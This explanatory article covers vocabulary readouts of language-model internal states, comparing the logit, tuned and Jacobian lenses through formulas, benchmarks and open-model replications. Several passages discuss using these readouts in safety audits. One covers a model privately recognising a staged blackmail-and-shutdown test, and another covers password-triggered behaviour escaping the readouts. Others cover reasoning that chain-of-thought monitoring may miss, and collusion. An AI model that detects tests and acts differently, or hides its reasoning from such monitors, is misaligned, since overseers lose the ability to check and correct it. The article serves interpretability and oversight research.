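# What vocabulary readouts of a language model's internal states show about its dispositions and its reasoning

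## Internal states, vocabulary readouts and stated reasoning

A vocabulary readout is a ranked list of words that researchers compute from the internal state of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude. The state is a long list of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at it, and a readout converts it into words from the model's own vocabulary. For example, when a model is halfway through a question about webs, the readout may rank "spider" high, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Readouts belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models. People use them to learn what a model is inclined to say and, increasingly, how it reasons. Researchers disagree about how far evidence of a model's inclinations is also evidence of its reasoning.

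### From text to a prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers tried the earliest of these readouts on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers.

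Each layer computes a correction to the vector it receives and adds it to that vector. If $h$ is the vector and $f$ is the function the layer learned in training, the result is $h + f(h)$. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and there is one such vector at each token position. The attention mechanism in each layer also brings in information from earlier positions. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the vector at "is" therefore starts as little more than the identity of that word but can come to reflect legs, animals and webs.

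To get a prediction, the model rescales the last layer's vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token. These scores are the logits:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\text{final}})$$

A token gets a high logit when the vector points in the direction of that token's row. A further function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

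$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A toy vocabulary of "8", "6" and "4" might have logits of 5, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. A token whose logit is two points higher than another's is roughly seven times as probable.

Multiplying any vector of the right length by $W_U$ produces a ranked list of tokens, even if the vector comes from an earlier layer or is random noise. This makes readouts easy to produce, but it also means that the mere existence of a top-ranked word proves little.

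### How a model writes out its reasoning

One pass through the layers gives a probability for each possible next token. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. If a user asks the model to reason first, or if its developers trained it to, the tokens before the answer form a chain of thought, such as "Spiders spin webs. Spiders have eight legs. The answer is 8."

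Writing out its reasoning lets a language model carry out longer chains of reasoning than it could otherwise. Information moves up through the model's layers and forward along the text. A layer can use information from earlier positions, but only what lower layers computed there. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another, however long the text is, unless the model writes a result as a token and reads it back in at the first layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes this loop as the model's only way to deliberate for more steps than its layers allow.

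In a related experiment, the same researchers deleted from Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal state the ten strongest directions that their readout method associates with words. They did this at each position across a band of middle layers, sparing words the model was about to output anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the deletion harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. They interpret this to mean that the written steps hold information the internal state would otherwise have to hold.

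A model produces each written token with a full pass through its layers, and most of what those layers compute is never written down, so the written steps are not a full transcript of the computation. For a question as easy as the one about webs, the model can output "8" without writing any steps. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, Nanda (2026), the head of a Google DeepMind interpretability team, argues that models are pushed to put intermediate results into the chain of thought because a single pass allows too few serial steps, especially for the hardest tasks. He expects this pressure to weaken as larger models do more in a single pass. If he is right, people who supervise models by reading their written reasoning will see a shrinking share of the models' reasoning.

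### The logit lens

Reading a language model's internal states as words became popular through a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020). The post took vectors from the middle layers of GPT-2 and applied the conversion that the model normally applies at the end, a method it called the logit lens. The resulting lists of words were surprisingly intelligible. The lowest layers sometimes gave nonsense, higher layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and later ones gave better guesses. The distribution was often close to its final form long before the last layer. In a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the early prediction after "an aut" was "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early prediction was "million" and the final one was a comma, although the right continuation was "billion".

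There is no guarantee that the lens will work on a model's middle layers. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer. Its predictions would be identical, but the lens would produce gibberish from its middle layers. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2's layers tend to share roughly one coordinate system. Each layer adds to the vector instead of rebuilding it, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. This tendency weakens the further a layer is from the output, and later lenses try to correct for that.

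The author qualified the name "lens" by noting that it is one way of extracting information from the state and shows some of what is going on, "not all of it". The state probably also contains information that no list of tokens would reveal. In one of the post's examples, a text reads "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say", and GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" the second time. At that position, however, the word reaches the top of the readout only in the very last layers. The model must have had the word available in some form to copy it, but the readout at that position gave little sign of it in most layers.

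In 2020, the list of words read from a middle layer was easy to interpret because it looked like a draft of the next token. The prompt about webs calls for a number of legs, so hardly anyone would continue "the animal that spins webs is" with "spider". If "spider" still ranks high in a middle layer, it is not a draft of "8", and a reader has to decide what it is.

### Four claims about "spider"

At least four claims are on offer. "Say" here means nothing more than putting out a token.

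1. "Spider" can be read from a middle layer. Some projection of the state onto the vocabulary ranks it near the top.
2. The state disposes the model to say "spider". Over the contexts the model might meet, a state like this one makes "spider" a more likely output.
3. The model uses "spider" to reach "8". If the part of the state that stands for the spider stood for another animal, and nothing else changed, the answer would change to match.
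4. The model, if asked, answers that it thought of a spider.

All four claims may well be true of this prompt, which makes it easy to infer one from another. But any of them could be true of a model without the next being true.

If the logit lens ranks "spider" third in a middle layer, that ranking depends only on one vector and one matrix. Whether the state disposes the model to say "spider" also depends on the later layers, which the logit lens leaves out. Those layers may amplify the component that produced the ranking, cancel it or leave it unused. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, gives considerably better evidence of such a disposition, because it ranks words by the average effect that small changes in a state have on the model's present and later outputs. However, that average is over a thousand prompts, and a tendency that holds across them can still be absent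 in a particular prompt.

Even if the model is disposed to say "spider", it may not use the word to reach its answer. A text about an animal that spins webs is likely to mention spiders, so representing the word helps a model predict the text whether or not it helps with the legs. The "8" could come from a direct association between webs, legs and the number. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's short account of the research, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Nanda describes a subtler version for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Champagne might call up a general Frenchness, which together with the request for a capital gives "Paris" directly. "France" would then appear in a readout without having served as a step. He thinks this unlikely for Anthropic's results because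 of a comparison of interventions, since the lists of words in the readouts could not have settled the question. The evidence that the model uses "spider" likewise comes from an intervention, in which Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the state and the answer became "6".

A model that uses an internal state won't necessarily report it either. When someone asks the model how it arrived at "8", the reply comes from new passes over a text that now includes the question. Those passes may draw on the earlier state, or they may reconstruct a plausible story from the prompt. An outside observer can't tell which happened in this example, because any competent reader of the prompt would name a spider, including a model that had reached "8" by bare association. A model can also fail to report content that is present in its state. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues planted a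 concept in the state, told the model that someone might have done so, and asked what it noticed. In one run of the test, the model named the concept 54 percent of the time.

Conversely, a word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model isn't using the corresponding concept. When Claude continues a passage whose lines all have the same width, it breaks its own lines at about the right place, which requires some running measure of length. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the readout while it did so.

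A written chain of thought is closest to the fourth claim, because it is also text that the model produces about how it reaches an answer. But the model writes it before answering and can then build on it. Faithfulness is how accurately this text represents what produced the answer. A readout could check faithfulness independently only if it supported the third claim, and by itself it supports only the first and perhaps the second.

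### The Jacobian lens and the audits of 2026

These distinctions mattered little outside interpretability research until July 2026, when Anthropic published the Jacobian lens and applied it to the safety testing of its own models. Gurnee and colleagues define the readout as a list of the words that a state is, "on average across contexts, disposed to make the model say". They also call the lens a "window into the model's unverbalized reasoning" and a natural tool for safety audits. In its summary, Anthropic goes further and describes seeing what Claude "is thinking but not saying".

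Both descriptions can be correct. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the states which dispose a model to speak are largely the same ones it reasons with, and they support this with interventions rather than by definition. The readout is harder to interpret outside the laboratory, where an auditor with a worrying transcript starts with a list of words and no intervention results. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down. Before the model writes anything, "fake" and "fictional" appear in the readout. The company's summary concludes that Claude has privately noticed that the scenario is staged. The researchers then removed the relevant directions and observed what the model did. Without that step, those two words would have been the only evidence that Claude had noticed.

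The researchers are more cautious than the summary suggests. They don't claim that monitoring these readouts is sufficient, partly because a well-practised bad habit might not show up in them. Nanda considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses about why a model did something but less useful for confirming them, and he expects many false positives. In the LessWrong discussion of *a global workspace in language models*, one commenter complained that the summary oversells the method compared with the paper and never mentions the logit lens, which, according to the paper, finds much of the same structure.

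Other groups took up the Jacobian lens within months, and they do not agree on what it reads.

- Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat its output as an expectation over the model's future readouts, which is a claim about coming words.
- *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) defines the target as information that the model does not output but could if asked, which is close to a claim about reports.
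- The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) files the method under "computational dispositions" and then describes its aim as finding out what the model is internally computing.
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tries it out as a predictor of behaviour in a model built for research on unspoken recognition of tests.

*U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, describes the drawback of averaging most explicitly. The direction the method assigns to a word reflects the model's general disposition to produce that word, not the word's role in a particular prompt. An auditor needs to know that role to explain a single transcript.

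## How the logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens turn an internal state into words

All three lenses use the model's own output step to convert an internal vector into token scores. The logit lens applies that step directly. The tuned lens first applies a map trained to predict the model's output, and the Jacobian lens first applies a map computed from the model's derivatives. The choice of map can change which word ranks first, so the ranked list depends on both the internal state and the map.

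### The three formulas

For a state $h$ at some layer $\ell$, the logit lens computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if every layer after $\ell$ added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

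The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, tries to translate between them. Each layer gets its own matrix $A_\ell$ and its own constant vector $b_\ell$, called the bias:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)\big)$$

An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix, here $A_\ell$, and adds a constant, $b_\ell$. To fit the map, researchers run the model on ordinary text and adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's next-token distribution closer to the model's final one. They measure the difference as KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike.

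The Jacobian lens needs no such training. A small change to $h$ at position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and changes the final-layer states at $t$ and at later positions $t'$. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that describes this. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$-th number of the final state per unit of change in the $j$-th number of $h$. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over positions and prompts. If the prompts together contain $N$ pairs of a position $t$ with itself or a later position $t'$, the average is

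$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{t \le t'}\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The readout is then

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

With the identity matrix in place of $J_\ell$, this is the logit lens again.

The researchers average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text like the model's training data. They run the model forward on each sequence and then backward once for every number in the final state. Each backward pass gives one row of every layer's table. A sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of a position with itself or a later one, so the average covers more than eight million pairs. Once the tables are computed, reading a state takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

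*REVEAL* (2026), a study of AI agents' recorded runs, refines the formula by noting that the official code sums over later positions and averages only over starting positions and prompts. If all sequences have the same length, the sum is a constant multiple of the average over all pairs. The normalisation removes that constant, and the ranking stays the same.

Gurnee and colleagues report that other details of the method matter little. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measure effects on the second-to-last layer because the last layer sometimes adds noise to the readouts. Holding the attention pattern fixed, or using medians instead of means, made only a small difference. The Jacobian lens beat the other two lenses even when averaged over as few as ten prompts.

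The Jacobian lens gives every token a direction in the state, called its J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which compares these vectors between language and vision models, writes the vector for token $t$ as $v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$. Here $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, multiplied by the fixed part of the final normalisation. The token's score is the dot product of $v_t$ and the state $h$, up to a factor that all tokens share. $v_t$ is also the direction in which a small change to $h$ raises the token's score fastest on average, so researchers can use it to change states as well as read them.

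### One state, different words

Suppose a state has only two numbers, and ignore normalisation. The direction for "spider" in the unembedding matrix is $(1, 0)$, the direction for "eight" is $(0, 1)$, and the state is $h = (0.2, 1.0)$.

| Lens | Map | Vector after the map | First word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | (0.2, 1.0) | eight |
| Jacobian lens | $J$ exchanges the two coordinates | (1.0, 0.2) | spider |
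| Tuned lens | $A$ changes nothing, $b = (0, 2)$ | (0.2, 3.0) | eight |

The calculation in each row is correct. If the later layers exchange the coordinates in this prompt, the second number will become "spider", and the Jacobian lens gives the more informative list. If they exchange them in most texts but not in this prompt, the Jacobian lens misleads. The tuned lens has a different weakness, which is that its bias can outweigh the state. Given the opposite state, $(1.0, 0.2)$, it returns $(1.0, 2.2)$, which still puts "eight" first.

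On Gemma-3-4b, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens give different readouts for the same prompt about webs. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks highest from layer 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" overtake it at layer 25. With the logit lens, neither "spider" nor "legs" had appeared by then.

The text used to fit a lens can also affect its output. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text produce words in different languages for the same hidden state. Its alternative breaks the unembedding matrix into features without using any text, and on 77 of 80 prompts the same feature dominated under both lenses. Gurnee and colleagues also varied their fitting text, for example by leaving out the first tokens of each sequence, and saw no meaningful improvement in average scores. Average scores can stay level while the words for a particular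 state change, so an auditor who relies on a single word might want to fit the lens twice, on different text.

### How well each lens recovers a known intermediate concept

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts to compare the lenses. Answering each prompt should require an intermediate concept that appears neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. The sets cover multi-step questions, associations, prompts in several languages, the order of arithmetic operations, poetry and typing errors. All the concepts have one-token names.

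The researchers picked one position in each prompt and checked whether the concept was among the top $k$ words at any layer. They repeated this for a range of $k$ and combined the results into one score per lens. A lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens against logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | modestly ahead | last |
| Associations | modestly ahead | last, recovers almost nothing |
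| Several languages | well ahead | last |
| Order of operations | well ahead | last |
| Poetry | well ahead | last, recovers almost nothing |
| Typing errors | well ahead | last |

The three lenses give different readouts for a question whose answer is the colour of Mars. From lower to upper layers, the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gives "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers, but lower down it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from about 38 percent of the way up.

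Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens as skipping ahead to the output. It does this because it is trained to match the model's final prediction. An early state may already reveal that the answer will be a colour, in which case the lens matches that prediction best by ranking likely colours above the intermediate concept. "Mars" appears in the tuned lens's readout at some layers, but below its predictions of the answer.

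In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens also predicts the output better than the logit lens does. The researchers traced this advantage to the bias $b_\ell$. When they removed it, the two lenses' readouts became almost identical, because training had hardly changed the matrix from the identity. The bias is the same for every state, like the $(0, 2)$ in the example above, so the improvement gives no information about the particular state being read.

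The test favours lenses that don't predict the next token. At the chosen position in the association and poetry prompts, the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict it will rank punctuation first. The test is fair for finding unspoken steps, but it doesn't show that the Jacobian lens is better for other purposes. The researchers also know only which concept the model *should* compute. If no lens shows that concept, the lenses may have failed, or the model may have reached its answer another way.

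### Does poor forecasting count in the Jacobian lens's favour?

The order reverses when the lenses are ranked by how closely their readouts match the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens, which is trained to match that distribution, does best at every depth. The Jacobian lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect". An unspoken step is by definition not the word the model is about to output, so a list with the next token at the top has less room for it. As further support, they report that the lens that best predicts the model's output recovers the fewest intermediate concepts, and that interventions along its directions change the model's answers less often than interventions along the Jacobian lens's.

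This answers the complaint that a readout should resemble the model's output, but it is very weak evidence for the lens, because a matrix of random numbers would also disagree with the model's next token. In the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens almost never agrees with the next token, and its words there are mostly noise. The evidence for the lens has to come from the concepts it recovers and from the interventions, and that evidence would be just as strong if the lens predicted the next token well.

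Good forecasting and good recovery also don't always trade off. Yan and colleagues rebuilt the Jacobian lens for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, using only the pairs of positions where one had the largest effect on the other. To measure recovery, they counted the combinations of layer and position where the intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten words. To measure forecasting, they counted how many consecutive layers, ending with the last, had the correct next token ranked first.

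| Position pairs used for the average | Places where the concept is in the top ten | Last layers with the right next token |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 20 percent | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1 percent | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| All except each position's effect on itself | 15.02 | 0.63 |
| Only each position's effect on itself | 17.07 | 1.00 |

Keeping the strongest 20 percent improved both measures on average, though it slightly lowered the count on the multi-step questions. Dropping each position's effect on itself hurt both. The other two rows show a mild trade-off between the two measures.

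The Jacobian lens's poor forecasts of the next token may not be consistent across models. *JLence*, a small code repository that rebuilds the method from its written description, measured how often each lens's top word matched the model's. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens matched 10.7 percent of the time and the logit lens 2.7 percent. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did as well or better in the middle layers. Treating disagreement with the next token as a merit would rank the Jacobian lens below the logit lens on the 7B model, where it is arguably more useful.

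### What the averaged derivative estimates

A derivative describes what a small change in a state would do, but the Jacobian lens multiplies the averaged derivative by the whole state, so it is not obvious that the product means anything.

Yan and colleagues offer a justification. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the final-layer states from the current position onwards. One can look for the formula $Wh + b$ that predicts $f(h)$ with the smallest squared error over ordinary text. The best matrix is the one familiar from linear regression:

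$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

A theorem of the statistician Charles Stein implies that the average derivative equals $W^*$ if the states follow a Gaussian distribution (the multidimensional bell curve) and $f$ is reasonably smooth. In that case, $J_\ell h$ is the best linear forecast of the model's upcoming final states, apart from a constant, and the readout lists the words those states favour.

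The bell-curve condition matters even when $h$ is a single number. For example, let $f(h) = h^3$, whose derivative is $3h^2$. If $h$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If $h$ is instead always very close to either 1 or −1, the average derivative is still about 3. But a line through $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ has slope 1, so the average derivative overstates the relationship about threefold.

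In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to Yan's argument because real states are not bell-shaped. The states of transformers, the architecture of these models, contain a few entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues already allow for this with a formula for the resulting error, and they add a second error for the curvature that no linear map can capture. On Qwen3-8B both errors shrink towards the output, so the account is more trustworthy in later layers. Another gap is that later final states depend on the rest of the text as well as on $h$, which Gurnee and colleagues concede when they use Stein's theorem to motivate a related lens.

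Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens as correlational and their Jacobian lens as causal. If Yan's ideal case held exactly, that argument would need rewording, because the average causal effect and the regression matrix would be the same matrix. The Jacobian lens would still differ in covering later positions as well as the next token, and in having no bias term.

Ostrow and colleagues first point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. In the two-number example, suppose half of all contexts leave the coordinates alone and the other half swap them. Every entry of the average matrix is then 0.5, so it turns $h$ into $(0.6, 0.6)$ and produces a tie between "spider" and "eight", which doesn't happen in any actual context. The researchers plotted individual and average Jacobians for four open models and found that the averages can differ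 considerably from the individual Jacobians.

They then work out what survives the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length one, the size of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect on the final states. The other two lie between 0 and 1: $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, and $\rho_c$ is high if it is the same in different contexts. For example, $\rho_\tau$ is high for the topic of a document, which changes slowly, and low for the type of the current word, which changes all the time. A direction that pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and the opposite way in the other half has $\rho_c = 0$, so it doesn't show up in the lens even if its effect is large every time. The researchers checked the theory on a small transformer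 trained on artificial sequences, where they could predict how the lens would rank different features. It is not yet known how well the theory predicts particular words in a large model.

Yan and colleagues find a different kind of selection, in which a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Some pairs link a position to itself or its near neighbours. Others involve a few positions that influence much of the later text or are influenced by much of the earlier text. "Now or later" in the definition of the lens therefore mostly means now, soon, or at one of these few positions.

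### The J-space and its share of the state

A vocabulary has more tokens than a state has numbers, so J-lens vectors can usually be combined to produce any state at all, and in many ways. To get a meaningful decomposition, Gurnee and colleagues restrict the combinations. They allow at most $k$ vectors, usually no more than 25, and no negative weights. The J-space at a layer is the set of all states that such a sum can reach:

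$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i \;:\; |S| \le k,\; c_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

An algorithm searches this set for the point nearest to a given state. That point is the state's J-space component, and subtracting it from the state gives the remainder. In the two-number example where $J$ exchanges the numbers, the vector for "spider" is $(0, 1)$ and the vector for "eight" is $(1, 0)$. With $k = 1$, the J-space component of $h = (0.2, 1.0)$ is $(0, 1.0)$, which is the "spider" vector, and the remainder is $(0.2, 0)$.

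The limit of 25 comes from a test in which the researchers added J-lens vectors one at a time until the next vector improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would have. In the middle layers, the median state reached that point at around 25 vectors. Together, the vectors explained at most about 10 percent of the states' variance, beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

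The 10 percent shows that most of what varies in the state lies outside the small set of words the decomposition picks out. *J-Space* warns that the figure is not a share of the dimensions or of the information in the state, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's thinking the lens reveals. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the averaging selects may explain arbitrarily much or arbitrarily little of the variance. How much a number in the state varies doesn't determine how much it affects later computation, so the 10 percent doesn't show that the words in a readout are unimportant.

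Sources use the term "J-space" differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* applies it to the range of layers where the lens works best, whereas Gurnee and colleagues define a J-space at every layer. Nanda distinguishes the J-space from the model's actual "cognitive space", which people hope the J-space approximates, so a word found in the J-space may not be in the cognitive space.

### Concepts with names of several tokens

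The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it can't show "blackmail" as a whole word if the vocabulary splits it into several tokens. In the test scenario with the executive's affair, the readout contained "black" and "ext". Readers may take "black" for the colour unless they already suspect blackmail.

The template lens is one of two extensions that Gurnee and colleagues tried. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that stop just before each word. For each word, they averaged the model's states at those stopping points, subtracted the mean over all words and rescaled the result. This lens gives "blackmail" directly, and it still performs well on words of two to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens does much worse on them. But somebody has to choose the words beforehand. The lens also sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, presumably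 because its directions also come from contexts where the word is about to appear.

The second extension, the oracle lens, uses additional trained models to propose whole phrases whose template directions together reconstruct the state. In the blackmail scenario, it produced "expose his affair and" at an innocuous word in an email's sign-off. It takes much more compute than either of the other two.

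In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) propose Concept Lens, a method that needs less computation. One of their prompts describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate step is "black hole". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens builds on this ranking in two stages.

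1. It takes first-token clues such as "black" from the readout, shows the model the original prompt and lets it complete each clue into candidate concepts.
2. It places each candidate in a fixed text, which tells the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. From the model's states during that unrelated sentence it computes a direction for the candidate. It then ranks candidates and ordinary tokens together by how well their directions match the original state.

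The second stage takes the order of the fragments into account, whereas a simple average of their vectors is the same for "black hole" and "hole black". To test the method, the researchers split 500 one-token words in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", built a direction from the pieces, and checked which word's known direction was closest to it. The closest was the right word 98.0 to 99.8 percent of the time, depending on the model. Using only the first fragment, or the average of both, gave the right word at most 66.8 percent of the time.

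The full procedure is much less reliable. On 2,400 prompts and five open models, it placed the target concept in the top ten at some middle layer for 36.6 percent of prompts when it started from the Jacobian lens, compared with 21.7 percent for the template lens. When the researchers added the right concept to the list of candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8 percent of cases, so the main difficulty is generating the right candidate.

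The model sees the prompt when it writes those candidates, so they will include concepts that a sensible reader would infer from the prompt. Ranking them against the original state partly guards against this. But the model is less likely to propose a concept that the prompt doesn't suggest, which may be the kind an auditor is looking for.

### What a list of words leaves out

Even if a readout named every concept perfectly, it would not show how the concepts are related. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that in their own example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" show that three concepts are present, but not that the spider has eight legs. They think it plausible that the model represents such relations in some way the lens can't show. This could be decisive for an audit, since "user", "deceive" and "shutdown" would appear whether the model was planning a deception or had spotted one.

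Some readouts make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues say that most positions in the middle layers give recognisable concepts, but they haven't measured how many don't. The unintelligible words might be noise from the averaging, traces of concepts without a one-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. Published examples come from the intelligible cases, so somebody who applies the lens to a new transcript should expect more unintelligible readouts than those examples show.

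In roughly the first third of the layers, almost every readout is noise. Either these layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or they hold something that the lens fails to pick up. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives some support to the first explanation. They blended the input vectors of two country names within ordinary sentences and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state shifted gradually with the mixture. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, it jumped from one country to the other when the mixture crossed a threshold. The experiment didn't use the Jacobian lens, but the change came at about the depth where the lens's readouts start to make sense. Something in the model does change there, but that doesn't prove the earlier layers have no content.

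*R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, provides evidence for the second explanation. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses for eight models, the R-lens uses the same estimator as the Jacobian lens but modifies the backward pass that computes the derivatives. The R-lens gives far fewer incoherent words in early layers, and its directions for intermediate concepts influence the model's answers more. It sometimes finds concepts that the Jacobian lens never shows. Concept Lens also did better in Gong's tests when it started from the R-lens, with 54.5 percent of targets in the top ten. At least part of the early noise therefore comes from the lens used.

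### Replications on open models

Most of the evidence in Gurnee's study comes from Claude models, whose internal states outsiders can't inspect. But the method is easy to try on open models, and several people have done so.

*JLence* covers two Qwen and two Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, all run on one Apple computer. Computing the full averaged Jacobian took about 90 seconds for the smallest model and 20 minutes for the largest. For a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 of Gemma-2-9b, with "France" close behind. The logit lens did not rank "Paris" first until layer 31. This replicates the finding that meaningful words appear at earlier layers with the Jacobian lens. It also shows that the Jacobian lens can rank the answer itself highly at an earlier layer, since "Paris" is the next token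 here and "France" is the intermediate step.

The repository claims to reproduce five of six headline findings, but one of the five only checks that the code computes the lens correctly. Another compares the model's one-word answers to questions about its desires with the words in its readout, and the repository itself calls these results anecdotal. It failed to reproduce the important finding that removing J-space directions harms flexible reasoning while sparing routine abilities. On a version of Gemma-2-9b trained to follow instructions, removing such directions lowered multi-step reasoning by 35.6 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 31.8 percent. The repository attributes the failure to the size of the models and to its simpler way of selecting directions. Both explanations are plausible, but its experiments do not distinguish between them.

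Yan and colleagues recovered intermediate concepts on Qwen3-8B with the original six prompt sets, averaging over only 200 examples. Gong and colleagues obtained usable first-token clues on five models of up to 70 billion parameters. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, the model on which nostalgebraist first showed the logit lens working. The readouts work on a fair range of recent open models, but the evidence for the claim that the J-space is reserved for flexible reasoning still comes mainly from Anthropic's experiments with Claude.

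## What it means for an internal state to dispose a model to say a word

A verbal disposition is an internal state's tendency to make a language model say a certain word. A state can have this tendency while the model is writing about something else. When "secret" appears in a readout, the tendency to say it does not by itself imply that the model is about to write the word, plans to keep a secret, believes that there is one, or is reasoning about one.

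### The definition

Let $v$ be one component of a state, such as a J-lens vector at a certain strength, and let $w$ be a word. In a context $c$, let $\Delta_w(v, c)$ be the average amount by which the component raises the score of $w$ at the current and later positions, compared with the same state without it. The verbal disposition is the mean of this effect over a range of contexts $C$:

$$D_w(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\Delta_w(v, c)\big]$$

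The Jacobian lens estimates this mean from derivatives, so the estimate is reliable for small components and approximate for large ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* points out that the average of linear effects is itself linear, so one averaged vector per word is enough.

The result depends on $C$. If Gurnee and colleagues had averaged over legal correspondence instead of general text, the same component might have favoured "confidential" over "secret", even though the state would be the same.

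Philosophers often start from a conditional analysis of dispositions, on which sugar is soluble if it would dissolve in water. This analysis includes a trigger (the water) and a response (dissolving). The lens has a response, the word, but no trigger, because it counts every context equally, whether or not the context gives the model a reason to use the word. Suppose one component raises "lightning" by 20 in one context out of a hundred and does nothing elsewhere, while another raises it by 1 everywhere. Most people would say the first component gives the model a strong disposition with a narrow trigger, but the lens ranks it well below the second because their average effects are 0.2 and 1. For the same reason, the readout may give little sign that someone has trained a model to behave differently when it sees a password.

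### Why average over contexts?

According to Gurnee and colleagues, a derivative computed on a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the use it is making of the concept in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts separates the two. In an invented example, ten prompts each ask for a different fact about spiders, such as their legs or their food. In each prompt, the "spider" component raises the answer's score by 3 and the score of "spider" by 1, because that word may come up later. The answer therefore gets the larger increase on any single prompt, but averaged over all ten, each answer gets only 0.3 while "spider" still gets 1. The average is highest for the word whose score the component raises regardless of the task, which makes the readout dispositional.

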